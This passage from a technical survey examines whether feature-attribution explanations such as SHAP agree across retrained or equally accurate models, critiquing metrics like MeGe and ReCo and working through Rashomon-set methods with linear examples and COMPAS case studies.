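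$$S_{(a,b)} = 2\,\lvert M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\rvert, \qquad C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} S_{(a,b)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of pairs. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 and a separability of 0. For two of their small networks the classifier was right 97.5% of the time, so separability was 0.95 and the pair's consistency was 0.05.

The experiments used handwritten digits and 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for oedema (here, fluid in the lungs). The copies differed in random seed, the order of the training images, or dropout rate, the share of units switched off at random during training.

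| Model | Data | Explainer | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (SVM) | Digits | SHAP | 0.94 | 94% |
| Fully connected network | Digits | SHAP | 0.07 | 98% |
| Convolutional network | Digits | SHAP | 0.07 | 99% |
| ResNet18 | Digits | SHAP | 0.00 | 99% |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | SHAP | 0.22 | 99% |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 | 76% |
| Ensemble of three DenseNets | X-rays | SHAP | 0.34 | 81% |
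| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 76% |

Watson and colleagues conclude that networks learn different features each time they are trained, and that this is a problem with deep learning, not with the explainers. But they chose the classifier because it detects small differences, so the low scores can result from small differences between the maps. Suppose copy $a$ always gives one pixel a value between 0.50 and 0.51, copy $b$ always gives it a value between 0.52 and 0.53, and all the other pixels match. A classifier can identify the copy every time, so consistency is zero, although the maps are almost identical.

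The score can also miss large differences, because the classifier receives one map at a time and does not compare the two copies' maps of the same image. If copy $a$ relies on the ears in half the photographs and the whiskers in the rest, and copy $b$ does the reverse, their maps never overlap on the same photograph. But both copies produce the same collection of maps, so the classifier does no better than chance and consistency is perfect. An explainer that returned fresh random noise would also get a perfect score, provided the tester measured accuracy on held-out maps. An advantage of this is that SHAP's sampling noise can't by itself produce a low score, because it does not indicate which copy a map came from.

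The comparison with SVMs does not show that an SVM relies on better evidence than a network does. Training an SVM is a convex problem, so every run should reach essentially the same solution whatever its seed or data order. Implementation invariance requires similar maps for such nearly identical functions, so the agreement between runs is reassuring about SHAP.

A shared starting point may also have raised the X-ray scores, since Watson and colleagues fine-tuned DenseNets already trained on other images. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found such an effect in sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features. It traces their reported stability across seeds to a common initialization.

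### Taking the predictions into account

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2022), in *How Good Is Your Explanation?*, compare the two maps of each image directly. They divide the data into five parts and train five copies, each on all the data except one part. For an image $x$ in part $i$, they measure the distance between the map for copy $i$, whose training data did not include $x$, and the map for each other copy $j$, whose training data did:

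$$\delta_x^{(i,j)} = 1 - \lvert \mathrm{Spearman}(\phi_x^{(i)}, \phi_x^{(j)}) \rvert$$

The distances go into two sets. $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ contains those for which both copies classified the image correctly, and $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$ those for which only one did. Fel and colleagues ignore cases in which both were wrong. Mean generalizability (MeGe) uses only the first set. If $\bar{d}$ is the average distance in it, then

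$$\text{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \bar{d}}$$

An average distance of 0.25 gives a MeGe of 0.8. The idea behind MeGe comes from learning theory, where an algorithm is stable if removing one training example barely changes the result. Fel and colleagues reason that if an explanation stays much the same when its image is removed from the training data, it must be based on something general.

Relative consistency (ReCo) measures how well a single threshold $\gamma$ separates the two sets, with small distances for copies that are both right and large distances for copies that contradict each other:

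$$\text{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma}\;\big[\text{TPR}(\gamma) + \text{TNR}(\gamma) - 1\big]$$

Here TPR is the share of distances in $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ at or below the threshold, and TNR is the share of distances in $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$ above it. Suppose the distances in $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and those in $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$ are 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8.

| Threshold $\gamma$ | TPR | TNR | TPR + TNR − 1 |
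|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2/4 | 4/4 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 4/4 | 2/4 | 0.50 |

No other threshold does better than 0.3, so ReCo is 0.75. This calculation uses the ordinary definitions of the two rates because Fel and colleagues describe ReCo as maximising balanced accuracy, which uses those definitions. Their printed formulas divide instead by the number of all distances below or above the threshold, which would give 0.80 here.

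### The same picture for every network

An explainer that ignores the network altogether shows how much the scores differ. Let it return the same picture of an image whichever copy it explains, as an edge detector does. The logistic regression of Watson and colleagues cannot tell the copies apart, so $C = 1$. Every distance $\delta$ is zero, so MeGe is also 1. For ReCo, a threshold of zero puts all of $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ on the correct side and all of $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$ on the wrong side:

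$$\text{TPR}(0) + \text{TNR}(0) - 1 = 1 + 0 - 1 = 0$$

No higher threshold gives a larger value, so ReCo is 0. With the denominators as printed, it would be undefined, because no distance lies above the threshold. ReCo therefore reveals a flaw in an explainer that gets a perfect score for plain agreement.

The same effect can raise the scores of explainers that only partly ignore the network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes on a black background, integrated gradients and gradient × input had a MeGe of 0.90, compared with 0.30 for the plain gradient. Both methods multiply by the input, so they assign zero to the black pixels for every copy. Fel and colleagues warn that this multiplication can raise MeGe. Both methods scored only 0.37 on ReCo.

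### Results by explainer and network

The table gives results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Fidelity here is the correlation between the total importance of a group of pixels and the fall in the network's output when the tester blanks them. RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages them, weighting each mask by the class score the network gives the masked image. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM. The output of a 1-Lipschitz network can't change by more than its input does.

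| Explainer | Fidelity, ResNet-18 | MeGe, ResNet-18 | MeGe, 1-Lipschitz | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
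| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The MeGe scores are more reliable as rankings than as absolute values. If the distance is one minus an absolute correlation, it is at most 1, so MeGe cannot be below 0.5. Several published scores are lower, so Fel and colleagues must have scaled the distance differently for those.

Changing the network affects the scores as much as changing the explainer. SmoothGrad's ReCo rises from 0.15 on ResNet-18 to 0.90 on the 1-Lipschitz network, while Grad-CAM++ goes from the best MeGe to the worst. On ImageNet, with the larger ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues prefer RISE, which scored 0.67 on fidelity, 0.66 on MeGe and 0.59 on ReCo. They present 1-Lipschitz networks as a way to get better explanations without changing the explainer.

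Fel and colleagues also damaged the networks by adding noise to some layers or by training on data with 5%, 10% or 30% wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage grew, but fidelity barely changed. The researchers see this as a limitation of fidelity, because an explanation can accurately describe a network with a poor strategy. It is equally a limitation of MeGe and ReCo as scores for explainers, since an explainer that accurately describes a damaged network gets a lower score because of the damage.

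### Right for different reasons, wrong for the same reason

ReCo assumes that two networks should have similar maps when both predict correctly and dissimilar maps when their predictions contradict each other, but both assumptions can fail.

In an image of 100 pixels, the earlier ears model, $f(x) = x_1$, and whiskers model, $g(x) = x_2$, each depend on one pixel. When both features are present, both models are right, so the distance between their maps belongs in $\mathcal{S}^{=}$. The correct maps mark different pixels, so their Spearman correlation is $-1/99$ and the distance is 0.99.

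Two models can both rely on the ears but use slightly different cut-offs, so that one predicts "cat" when $x_1 > 0.49$ and the other when $x_1 > 0.51$. They contradict each other on an image with $x_1 = 0.50$, so the distance between their maps belongs in $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$. The correct maps are identical, so this distance is 0. If each map instead explains the class its own model chose, the two maps have opposite signs, but the distance is still 0 because the distance formula uses an absolute value.

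In a test with only these two cases, a perfectly accurate explainer would get a ReCo of 0, the same as the explainer that ignores the network. The second case is probably common, because copies trained on nearly the same data are most likely to disagree about images near the boundary between two classes, where a small shift in the boundary can change the prediction.

Image difficulty can also produce a high ReCo. Images that only one of two copies classifies correctly tend to be hard, and maps of hard images may vary more between copies whether or not the predictions agree. The design of Fel and colleagues would allow a control for this, because it compares the copy trained without a given image to each of the other four. When the first copy classifies the image correctly and only some of the other four do, that image contributes distances to both sets. Comparing the sets within each such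 image would remove the effect of difficulty.

### A hundred networks and one loan applicant

Neither score measures how much a difference between maps would matter to a person who receives the explanation. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, studied this with three datasets on credit and insurance risk. For each dataset, they chose the best of 408 model configurations and trained it 100 times, changing only the seed that controls the starting weights and data order. They computed SHAP explanations for 1,000 people and compared them across every pair of models. The explainer used the same random samples for every model, so two models with identical outputs would have received identical explanations.

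One measure is the probability that two models differ in their five most important features or in the signs of those features. It is strict because swapping the fifth and sixth features counts as a difference. A second measure is the probability that a top-five feature changes sign, counting against the applicant under one model and in the applicant's favour under the other. The last column gives the second measure for the best 36 of 1,224 models with varying designs and settings.

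| Dataset | Top five differ | Sign change, seed only | Sign change, varied designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 67% | 9% | 55% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 47% | 10% | 29% |
| Safe Driver | 61% | 0.6% | 24% |

These figures use a sample of real people as SHAP's baseline. For the same networks with an average applicant as the baseline, the top five differed 88% of the time on the credit card data instead of 67%. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) concludes that nobody can justify a claim of stable explanations without naming the attribution method.

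Brunet and colleagues also tested whether explanations vary most for people about whom the models disagree. They found almost no relationship on two datasets, with correlations between −0.17 and 0.23, and a weak to moderate one on Give Me Some Credit. So a company can't find unstable explanations by looking for unstable predictions. This is because a prediction depends on a function's value at one point, while an explanation also depends on the function's shape nearby, and two curves can have the same value at a point but opposite slopes.

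A linear model shows when signs are likely to flip. In ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty $\alpha$ on large weights), the Shapley value of a standardised feature is its weight times its value, $\theta_k x_k$, so it changes sign when the weight does. If the features are independent and the loss may exceed the best possible by $\varepsilon$, the weight can lie anywhere within

$$\theta_k^* \pm \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\overline{x_k^2} + \alpha}}$$

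where $\theta_k^*$ is the best weight and $\overline{x_k^2}$ the feature's average square. With a denominator of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, any weight between −0.1 and 0.1 can change sign. Correlation widens the range, because one feature can take over credit from another. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 and no penalty, the same algebra gives ±0.23.

### Which randomness, which task, which level of detail

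Later studies separate the sources of randomness. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in starting weights, only in data order or only in dropout pattern. They compared two networks' maps only where both networks predicted the same class, and measured the overlap between the top-ranked features. On tabular data, different starting weights generally produced the least overlap. On images, the source of randomness made much less difference. Watson and colleagues had found about the same consistency for every kind of change, but most of their scores on digits were too close to zero to show a difference.

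Two random maps share on average 10% of their top 10% of features, however many features there are, and having more features only makes the overlap less variable. The number of features therefore does not explain the higher average agreement on images, although Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement may be more likely there because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 photograph is about 307 values. They concede that they cannot attribute the contrast between tables and images to the data, because they used a different architecture for each.

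The task affects agreement at least as much. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model to classify ten-word sentences by whether they contained "John" or "James", the only difference between the two classes. They kept 100 copies, all with perfect accuracy, made explanation maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, and correlated each copy's map with the average map of the others. The maps marked the name, and agreement was close to perfect. When they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class, agreement for that class fell to about 0.7.

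The 0.7 correlation is hard to interpret as a success or a failure. The evidence is a missing word, and the maps can only mark words that are present. The copies still agreed to some extent, with higher values at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Correlating with an average also makes agreement look higher than it is between individual copies. If all the maps vary to the same degree, a correlation of 0.7 with the average corresponds to about 0.49 between two copies.

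Agreement also depends on how much detail the explanation contains. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) used four different seeds to retrain networks that plan delivery routes. The top-ranked stop matched in about half of the comparisons. The most important family of features matched in 95–99% for one design and about 63% for the least consistent design. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports average correlations across seeds of 0.99 for random forests and 0.91 for neural networks, but these compare one overall ranking of features per model. Such a ranking can be stable even if the explanations of individual matches or players are not.

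### Finding the source of a disagreement

Low agreement may come from the explainer, the training procedure, or data that several rules fit equally well. Watson and colleagues blame the networks and "not necessarily the explanation techniques", mainly because consistency correlated only weakly with two measures of explanation quality, at 0.4 and −0.3. But a weak correlation does not show that the explanations were accurate, and a dozen or so models are too few to estimate it well. Their comparison of hidden layers is better evidence, because it found that retrained copies differed in their convolutional layers, though their last layers were similar.

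Random noise in the explainer is the easiest cause of disagreement to check. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that SHAP can return different values for the same model and input when its internal seed changes, and proposes varying the model's seed and the explainer's seed separately. If two explainer runs on one network disagree as much as runs on two networks, the disagreement is not evidence about training. Brunet and colleagues remove this noise by reusing the samples, and *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) avoids it by applying SHAP to logistic regression, where the calculation is deterministic.

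Repeating a calculation cannot reveal an error that the explainer makes every time, so a task with a known answer is a useful second control. The near-perfect agreement on "John" and "James" shows that layer-wise relevance propagation can give retrained copies the same correct map. If agreement falls on a harder task, the copies themselves may differ, but the explainer may also be less accurate on harder tasks.

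The most direct control is to change the input and compare the effect on both networks. Suppose the map for copy $a$ marks the ears and the map for copy $b$ does not. If covering the ears changes the output of $a$ but not of $b$, the maps differ because the networks do. If it changes both outputs equally, at least one map is probably wrong. This test has the usual problems of deletion, but both networks receive the same altered photograph.

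Copies can rely on different features even when nothing went wrong in training. If ears and whiskers always occur together in the training photographs, the seed may determine which of them a copy relies on. Watson and colleagues think a medical network should be accurate and also learn all the causal features. By that standard, a copy that relies on the ears alone has learned too little.

*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) recommends combining several models. The average of the ears model and the whiskers model is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, and the correct explanation of this new model splits the credit equally. Explanations therefore become more consistent because the model being explained has changed. The gain can be small, as when combining three DenseNets raised the consistency of Watson and colleagues' X-ray explanations only from 0.33 to 0.34.

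## Explanations across sets of equally accurate models

In the earlier example, ears and whiskers always had equal values, so the two models were equally accurate. Features in real data are rarely exact duplicates, but close correlation has almost the same effect. A linear example with two features shows how much accurate explanations can differ between models with nearly equal errors.

### Two features that almost coincide

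Let the quantity to predict be $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$, where $x_1$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ both have variance 1. The second feature is a slightly noisy copy of the first, $x_2 = x_1 + \eta$, where $\eta$ has variance 0.01. All three variables ($x_1$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$) are independent and average zero. Now take every model that divides a total weight of 1 between the two features:

$$f_a(x) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2 = x_1 + (1-a)\,\eta$$

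Its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f_a)^2\big] = 1 + 0.01\,(1-a)^2$$

The best model has $a = 1$ and an error of 1. For every $a$ between 0 and 2, the error is at most 1.01, so all these models have errors within 1% of the best. Yet the model with $a = 1$ uses only $x_1$ and has the gradient map $(1, 0)$, while the model with $a = 0$ uses only $x_2$ and has the gradient map $(0, 1)$. Both maps are exact.

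One model would output 1 and the other 0 on an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. But the data contain no such input, because $x_2$ typically lies within about 0.1 of $x_1$.

Suppose a tester draws models uniformly from this range and scores an explainer by how often its explanations of two models name the same top feature. The weight on $x_1$ is larger when $a > 0.5$, which is true of three quarters of the models. Two random models therefore share a top feature with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$, so an explainer that describes every model perfectly scores 62.5%. An explainer that always names $x_1$ scores 100%. To interpret any score that compares maps between models, the tester has to know how much accurate maps would agree. Here that requires knowing $a$ for each model, which the tester cannot infer from accuracy.

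### More data helps, by an amount that varies

A least-squares fit within this family estimates the best $a$ with a standard error of about $10/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples. With 100 examples, the standard error is 1, so models fitted to different samples can easily have values of $a$ near 0 or 2. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.1. If $\eta$ had a variance of 1 instead of 0.01, 100 examples would be enough to reach a standard error of 0.1.

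Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, used five public datasets to measure how sample size affects SHAP importances. For each dataset, they chose the three best-performing of 17 model types, none of them neural networks. They trained these on samples that started at 16 examples and doubled each time, and compared the models' SHAP importances with a consensus, the average over all the models at the largest sample size.

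Similarity to the consensus rose with sample size on three datasets, with correlations of 0.77, 0.86 and 0.88. Below 128 examples the explanations varied so much that Poiret and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from them. Part of the rise comes from the method, because a model trained on the largest sample is compared with an average that includes its own explanations. They also compared copies of one model trained on different parts of the same sample. Agreement between the copies also rose with sample size, but after correction for multiple tests the trend was significant only on the largest dataset.

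The other two datasets show why 128 is not a general threshold. On a set of 100 student records, the models reached 96–100% accuracy and agreed almost from the start. On 1,000 German credit records, the models never predicted much better than chance, and agreement had no significant relationship with sample size. In the diabetes data, copies trained on very small samples agreed closely but predicted badly. Agreement fell as the sample grew, then rose again. High agreement between inaccurate models therefore does not show that the sample is large enough.

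### How tuning and the choice of metric change the verdict

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, distinguish three comparisons:

- **Numerical stability:** the same explainer runs repeatedly on one model.
- **Solution diversity:** one explainer runs on two models.
- **The disagreement problem:** two explainers run on one model.

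They trained 100 small networks on each of three numerical datasets (dry beans, breast tumours and radar signals) and 20 networks on news articles. Networks trained on the same dataset differed only in their starting weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. The output probabilities of these networks were almost indistinguishable.

The stability tests show that a badly tuned explainer can easily produce variation that looks like a difference between models. KernelSHAP approximates SHAP values by sampling. With 25 samples, the default in the software, its maps differed between runs by an average distance of 0.6 on the bean data and over 80,000 on the tumour data. A likely reason is that KernelSHAP fits a regression with one coefficient per feature. The bean data have 16 features and the tumour data have 30, so 25 samples cannot determine all the coefficients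 for the tumours. With 50 samples the distance fell to 0.45.

The right setting also differed between networks trained on the same data, sometimes by a factor of twelve. A tester who uses one setting for every network may therefore count sampling error as disagreement. Müller and colleagues used larger settings for the rest of their experiments.

The measured disagreement between networks depended on how the distance between their maps was defined. One type of measure counts the top-ranked features two maps share, and the other is Euclidean distance. The maps $(0.50, 0.49, 0.01)$ and $(0.49, 0.50, 0.01)$ are only 0.014 apart but have different top features, while $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(5, 1, 0)$ are 5 apart and rank every feature identically. In the experiments, the two types of measure usually gave very different results, and which one showed more disagreement depended on the dataset and the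 explainer.

The choice of measure also affected the comparison of explainers. For each network, Müller and colleagues ranked the ten pairs of explainers from most to least similar, then correlated these rankings between networks. The average correlation was 0.57–0.73 with the top-feature measures and 0.69–0.95 with Euclidean distance. These averages probably overstate how consistent the rankings were, because they include only statistically significant correlations and so leave out those near zero.

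The datasets have no known correct maps, so the experiments do not show how much of the diversity comes from the networks and how much from the explainers. Müller and colleagues conclude that an explanation computed for one model should not be reused for another, however similar their performance, and this advice holds whatever the source of the diversity.

### When agreement tracks the structure of the data

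Many researchers use explanations to learn about the world instead of about a model. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. The share was 16.1% in leading journals.

To test this practice, they simulated 81 datasets from known formulas and measured two properties of the explanations. Direction alignment is how often an explanation correctly indicates whether changing a feature would raise or lower the true outcome. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the feature importances computed for the trained model and those computed for the true formula. Both were high on average, but in the worst cases SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5.

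Wang and colleagues then took the ten best models for each dataset, all within 3% of one another in accuracy, and asked whether agreement among them predicts alignment. Explanation agreement is the average rank correlation between two models' feature importances. Prediction agreement is the share of cases that two models give the same label. Each number in the table is a correlation between a type of agreement and a type of alignment.

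| Explainer | Type of agreement | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

Agreement between explanations is a good guide to whether features are ranked correctly but a poor guide to whether their directions are correct. This is as expected, because the agreement score ranks features by absolute value and so discards the signs. Wang and colleagues write that explanation agreement is consistently more informative than prediction agreement, but it is slightly less informative for SHAP's direction alignment.

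The correlation of 0.792 is also weak evidence that SHAP is a good explainer. Wang and colleagues apply SHAP to both the trained model and the true formula, so an error it makes on both can cancel out. An explainer that ignored the model and always returned the same ranking would have perfect agreement and perfect strength alignment.

Correlation between features was the strongest data-related cause of misalignment, as expected from the worked example. In one dataset, the same feature ranked anywhere from first to eleventh out of 20 across equally accurate models. Averaging the explanations of the ten models improved SHAP's directions somewhat, but serious failures remained. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods, such as experiments.

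### Explaining a model and learning about the data

The worked example shows why agreement across models matters differently to the engineer repairing one network and the chemist studying toxicity. The map $(0, 1)$ accurately explains $f_0$, which uses only $x_2$, but it is misleading about what generates $y$. Disagreement between explanations of equally accurate models is therefore a reason not to draw conclusions about the data from any one of them. It indicates a fault in the explainer only if the models use the same evidence.

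Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion about the data. Suppose many analysts fit ridge regression to large samples from the worked example. With a penalty of 0.1 on the squared weights, they all get weights of about 0.50 for $x_1$ and 0.45 for $x_2$. Their maps agree and describe their models correctly, but the rule that generates $y$ gives $x_2$ no weight. The analysts agree because they all use a penalty that is smaller when weight is spread across correlated features.

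### Model class reliance: the range over all good models

One response to disagreement is to study the whole Rashomon set, the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* starts with a measure of how much one model depends on one feature. The analyst scrambles the feature's values across examples, so that they carry no information about the outcome, and divides the new error by the old one:

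$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{error of } f \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{error of } f \text{ on the original data}}$$

A model reliance of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference, and 2 means that the error doubles. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest value in the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\Big[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}} MR(f),\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}} MR(f)\Big]$$

A low maximum means that no good model relies much on the feature, so analysts can drop it with little loss of accuracy. A high minimum means that every good model relies heavily on it. The values for the worked example are as follows.

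| $a$ | Error | Gradient map | Reliance on $x_1$ | Reliance on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0100 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.0025 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.0000 | (1, 0) | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.0025 | (1.5, −0.5) | 5.49 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.0100 | (2, −1) | 8.92 | 2.98 |

Model class reliance ranges from 1 to 8.92 for $x_1$ and from 1 to 2.98 for $x_2$. The lower bound of 1 means that, for each feature, some good model does not rely on it, so neither feature is indispensable.

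The high values come partly from unrealistic inputs. Scrambling $x_1$ while leaving $x_2$ alone produces pairs such as $(2, -1)$, which never occur in the data. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* also describes a conditional version, which measures how much a model relies on information in $x_1$ that $x_2$ does not contain. It replaces $x_1$ with a random value that is plausible given $x_2$. For the best model in the example, this would raise the error by only 2%, instead of tripling it.

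Fisher, Rudin and Dominici applied model class reliance to COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the system, so they fitted a flexible family of models to its scores. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This inference requires at least one good model in the family to rely on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

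### Clouds and distributions of importance

Separate ranges for $x_1$ and $x_2$ hide the fact that no good model ignores both. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, keep this information by recording each model's reliance on all $p$ features together:

$$VIC(\mathcal{R}) = \{\,(MR_1(f), \dots, MR_p(f)) : f \in \mathcal{R}\,\}$$

The cloud for the worked example is the curve traced by the last two columns of the table. As $a$ goes from 0 to 1, reliance on $x_1$ rises while reliance on $x_2$ falls, so the features are substitutes. When $a$ exceeds 1, reliance on both rises, because the model puts too much weight on $x_1$ and subtracts $x_2$ to compensate. The curve does not pass through $(1, 1)$, which would mean ignoring both features.

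Dong and Rudin illustrate the use of such a cloud with a thought experiment about reoffending. In it, people who have committed a crime are more likely to commit another, whatever their race or age, but courts are more likely to convict those who are young or Black. Models that rely mainly on race, on age or on recorded convictions might then predict about equally well. If one model relied on race, that would not mean that reoffending depends on race. The cloud would show that race matters only in models that rely less on age and criminal record.

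For most model families, the analyst has to search for the good models. For logistic regression, Dong and Rudin draw random weights around the best model and discard those whose error is too high. They fit an ellipsoid to the remaining weights, draw new weights from a slightly larger ellipsoid, and repeat until the boundary stops changing. *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (Ning, Ong and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to SHAP values.

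The range and the cloud also depend on which examples happen to be in the dataset. With 100 examples, the centre of the range of $a$ in the worked example shifts by about 1 from one sample to the next. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2023) reports that both the size of the Rashomon set and model class reliance are unstable when analysts resample the data. Its remedy, which *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) summarises, has four steps:

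1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original examples, with replacement.
2. Find the good models for that dataset.
3. Compute each feature's importance in each of those models.
4. Repeat many times and pool the values into one distribution per feature.

The analyst can then report an average or an interquartile range instead of only the extremes, which may come from a single unusual model. However, the result now depends on how much weight each model gets in the pool.

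### Keeping only what every good model supports

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, explain individual predictions using only statements that are true of every model in the Rashomon set. They leave out a feature unless its attribution has the same sign in all of these models. Among the remaining features, they call one more important than another only if every model ranks them that way. The result is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of features unranked.

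They use five neural networks to show why averaging is not enough. The true function treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ symmetrically, gives $x_3$ a smaller role at the chosen input and ignores $x_4$. Four of the networks rank $x_2$ above $x_1$. The fifth, which has the second-lowest error, ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$. Averaging the attributions or the ranks puts $x_2$ first, even though the function does not favor it. The partial order places both $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, does not rank them against each other, and omits $x_4$ because the networks disagree about the sign of its attribution.

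Checking a whole Rashomon set means solving an optimisation problem. To confirm that a feature's attribution is always positive, it is enough to find its minimum over the set and check that this is above zero. In the worked example, if the error may exceed the best by $\tau$, then

$$a = 1 \pm 10\sqrt{\tau}$$

gives the extremes. At the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, with zero as the baseline, the attributions are $a$ and $1 - a$. For $\tau = 0.0025$ they range from 0.5 to 1.5 for $x_1$ and from −0.5 to 0.5 for $x_2$. All good models agree that $x_1$ raises the output, and $x_2$ drops out. At $\tau = 0.01$ the set includes the model with $a = 0$, which gives $x_1$ no credit, so even the statement about $x_1$ fails.

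For linear models with more features, the set of good weights is an ellipsoid, and Laberge and colleagues give a formula for the minimum and maximum attribution. For random forests, which average many decision trees, they train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that contains at least $m$ of them. The lowest possible attribution is the average of the $m$ lowest attributions among the individual trees.

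Laberge and colleagues used the method to compare two defendants with different COMPAS scores. A 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences scored 6, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences scored 3. In the best model they fitted to the scores, race helped to explain the gap. Among models with a loss up to 2% higher, race had the opposite sign in some, but age had the largest role in all of them. They caution that their models use seven features, while COMPAS uses 137.

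Their income example deserves more caution than they give it. They considered all forests with at least 798 of the same 1,000 trees and found that none treated gender as important for a certain woman's low prediction. They suggest a company could argue in court that none of its models rely on gender. But any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, so much of their agreement comes from how they built the set. The data also include a relationship feature with values such as "husband" and "wife", which can carry the same information as gender.

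Laberge and colleagues defend requiring unanimity, even when one model disagrees with 999 others, because that model also meets the chosen standard of accuracy. They also note that majority votes can produce cycles. If three models rank features as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A.

### Which models belong to the set

All of these methods require a tolerance, and no one has found a principled way to set it. In the worked example, $x_1$ never ranks below $x_2$ at a tolerance of 0.25%, but at 1% the order can reverse. Müller and colleagues allowed a 5% difference in accuracy, and Wang and colleagues allowed 3%. Laberge and colleagues plot how many statements still hold as the tolerance grows and look for a tolerance beyond which the number falls only slowly, so that a slightly higher one would rule out few of them.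 This makes the statements less sensitive to the exact tolerance, but it doesn't show that models beyond that tolerance are wrong.

The choice of model family can matter more than the tolerance. Suppose an analyst in the worked example removes $x_2$ and considers only models of the form $a\,x_1$. At the same 1% tolerance, model class reliance for $x_1$ is 2.78 to 3.18 instead of 1 to 8.92. Every good model now relies heavily on $x_1$, though the data have not changed. In a study of house prices, Laberge and colleagues similarly kept only one feature from each highly correlated pair because they expected correlated features to worsen the disagreement.

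*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* describes calculating model class reliance for neural networks as an open problem, and Laberge and colleagues think the set of good models may be too large to estimate realistically. Researchers usually retrain a network many times instead, but training reaches only some of the good models. Even in the worked example, gradient descent from weights near zero quickly brings the total weight to 1, split about equally between the features. It then moves towards $a = 1$ about 400 times more slowly. A hundred copies stopped early would all have $a$ close to 0.5, although $a$ ranges from 0 to 2 among the good models.

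In the credit study by Brunet and colleagues, important features changed sign far more often when the design and settings varied than when only the random seed did. Laberge and colleagues propose, as future work, training a few networks to be as different as possible while remaining accurate.

A sample of networks can disprove a claim about all equally accurate networks but cannot prove one. If one accurate network does not use a feature, the feature is not necessary for accuracy. Even if a hundred retrained networks all rely on the feature, there may be another accurate network, not found by training, that does not.

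## A score that requires explanations to follow the model

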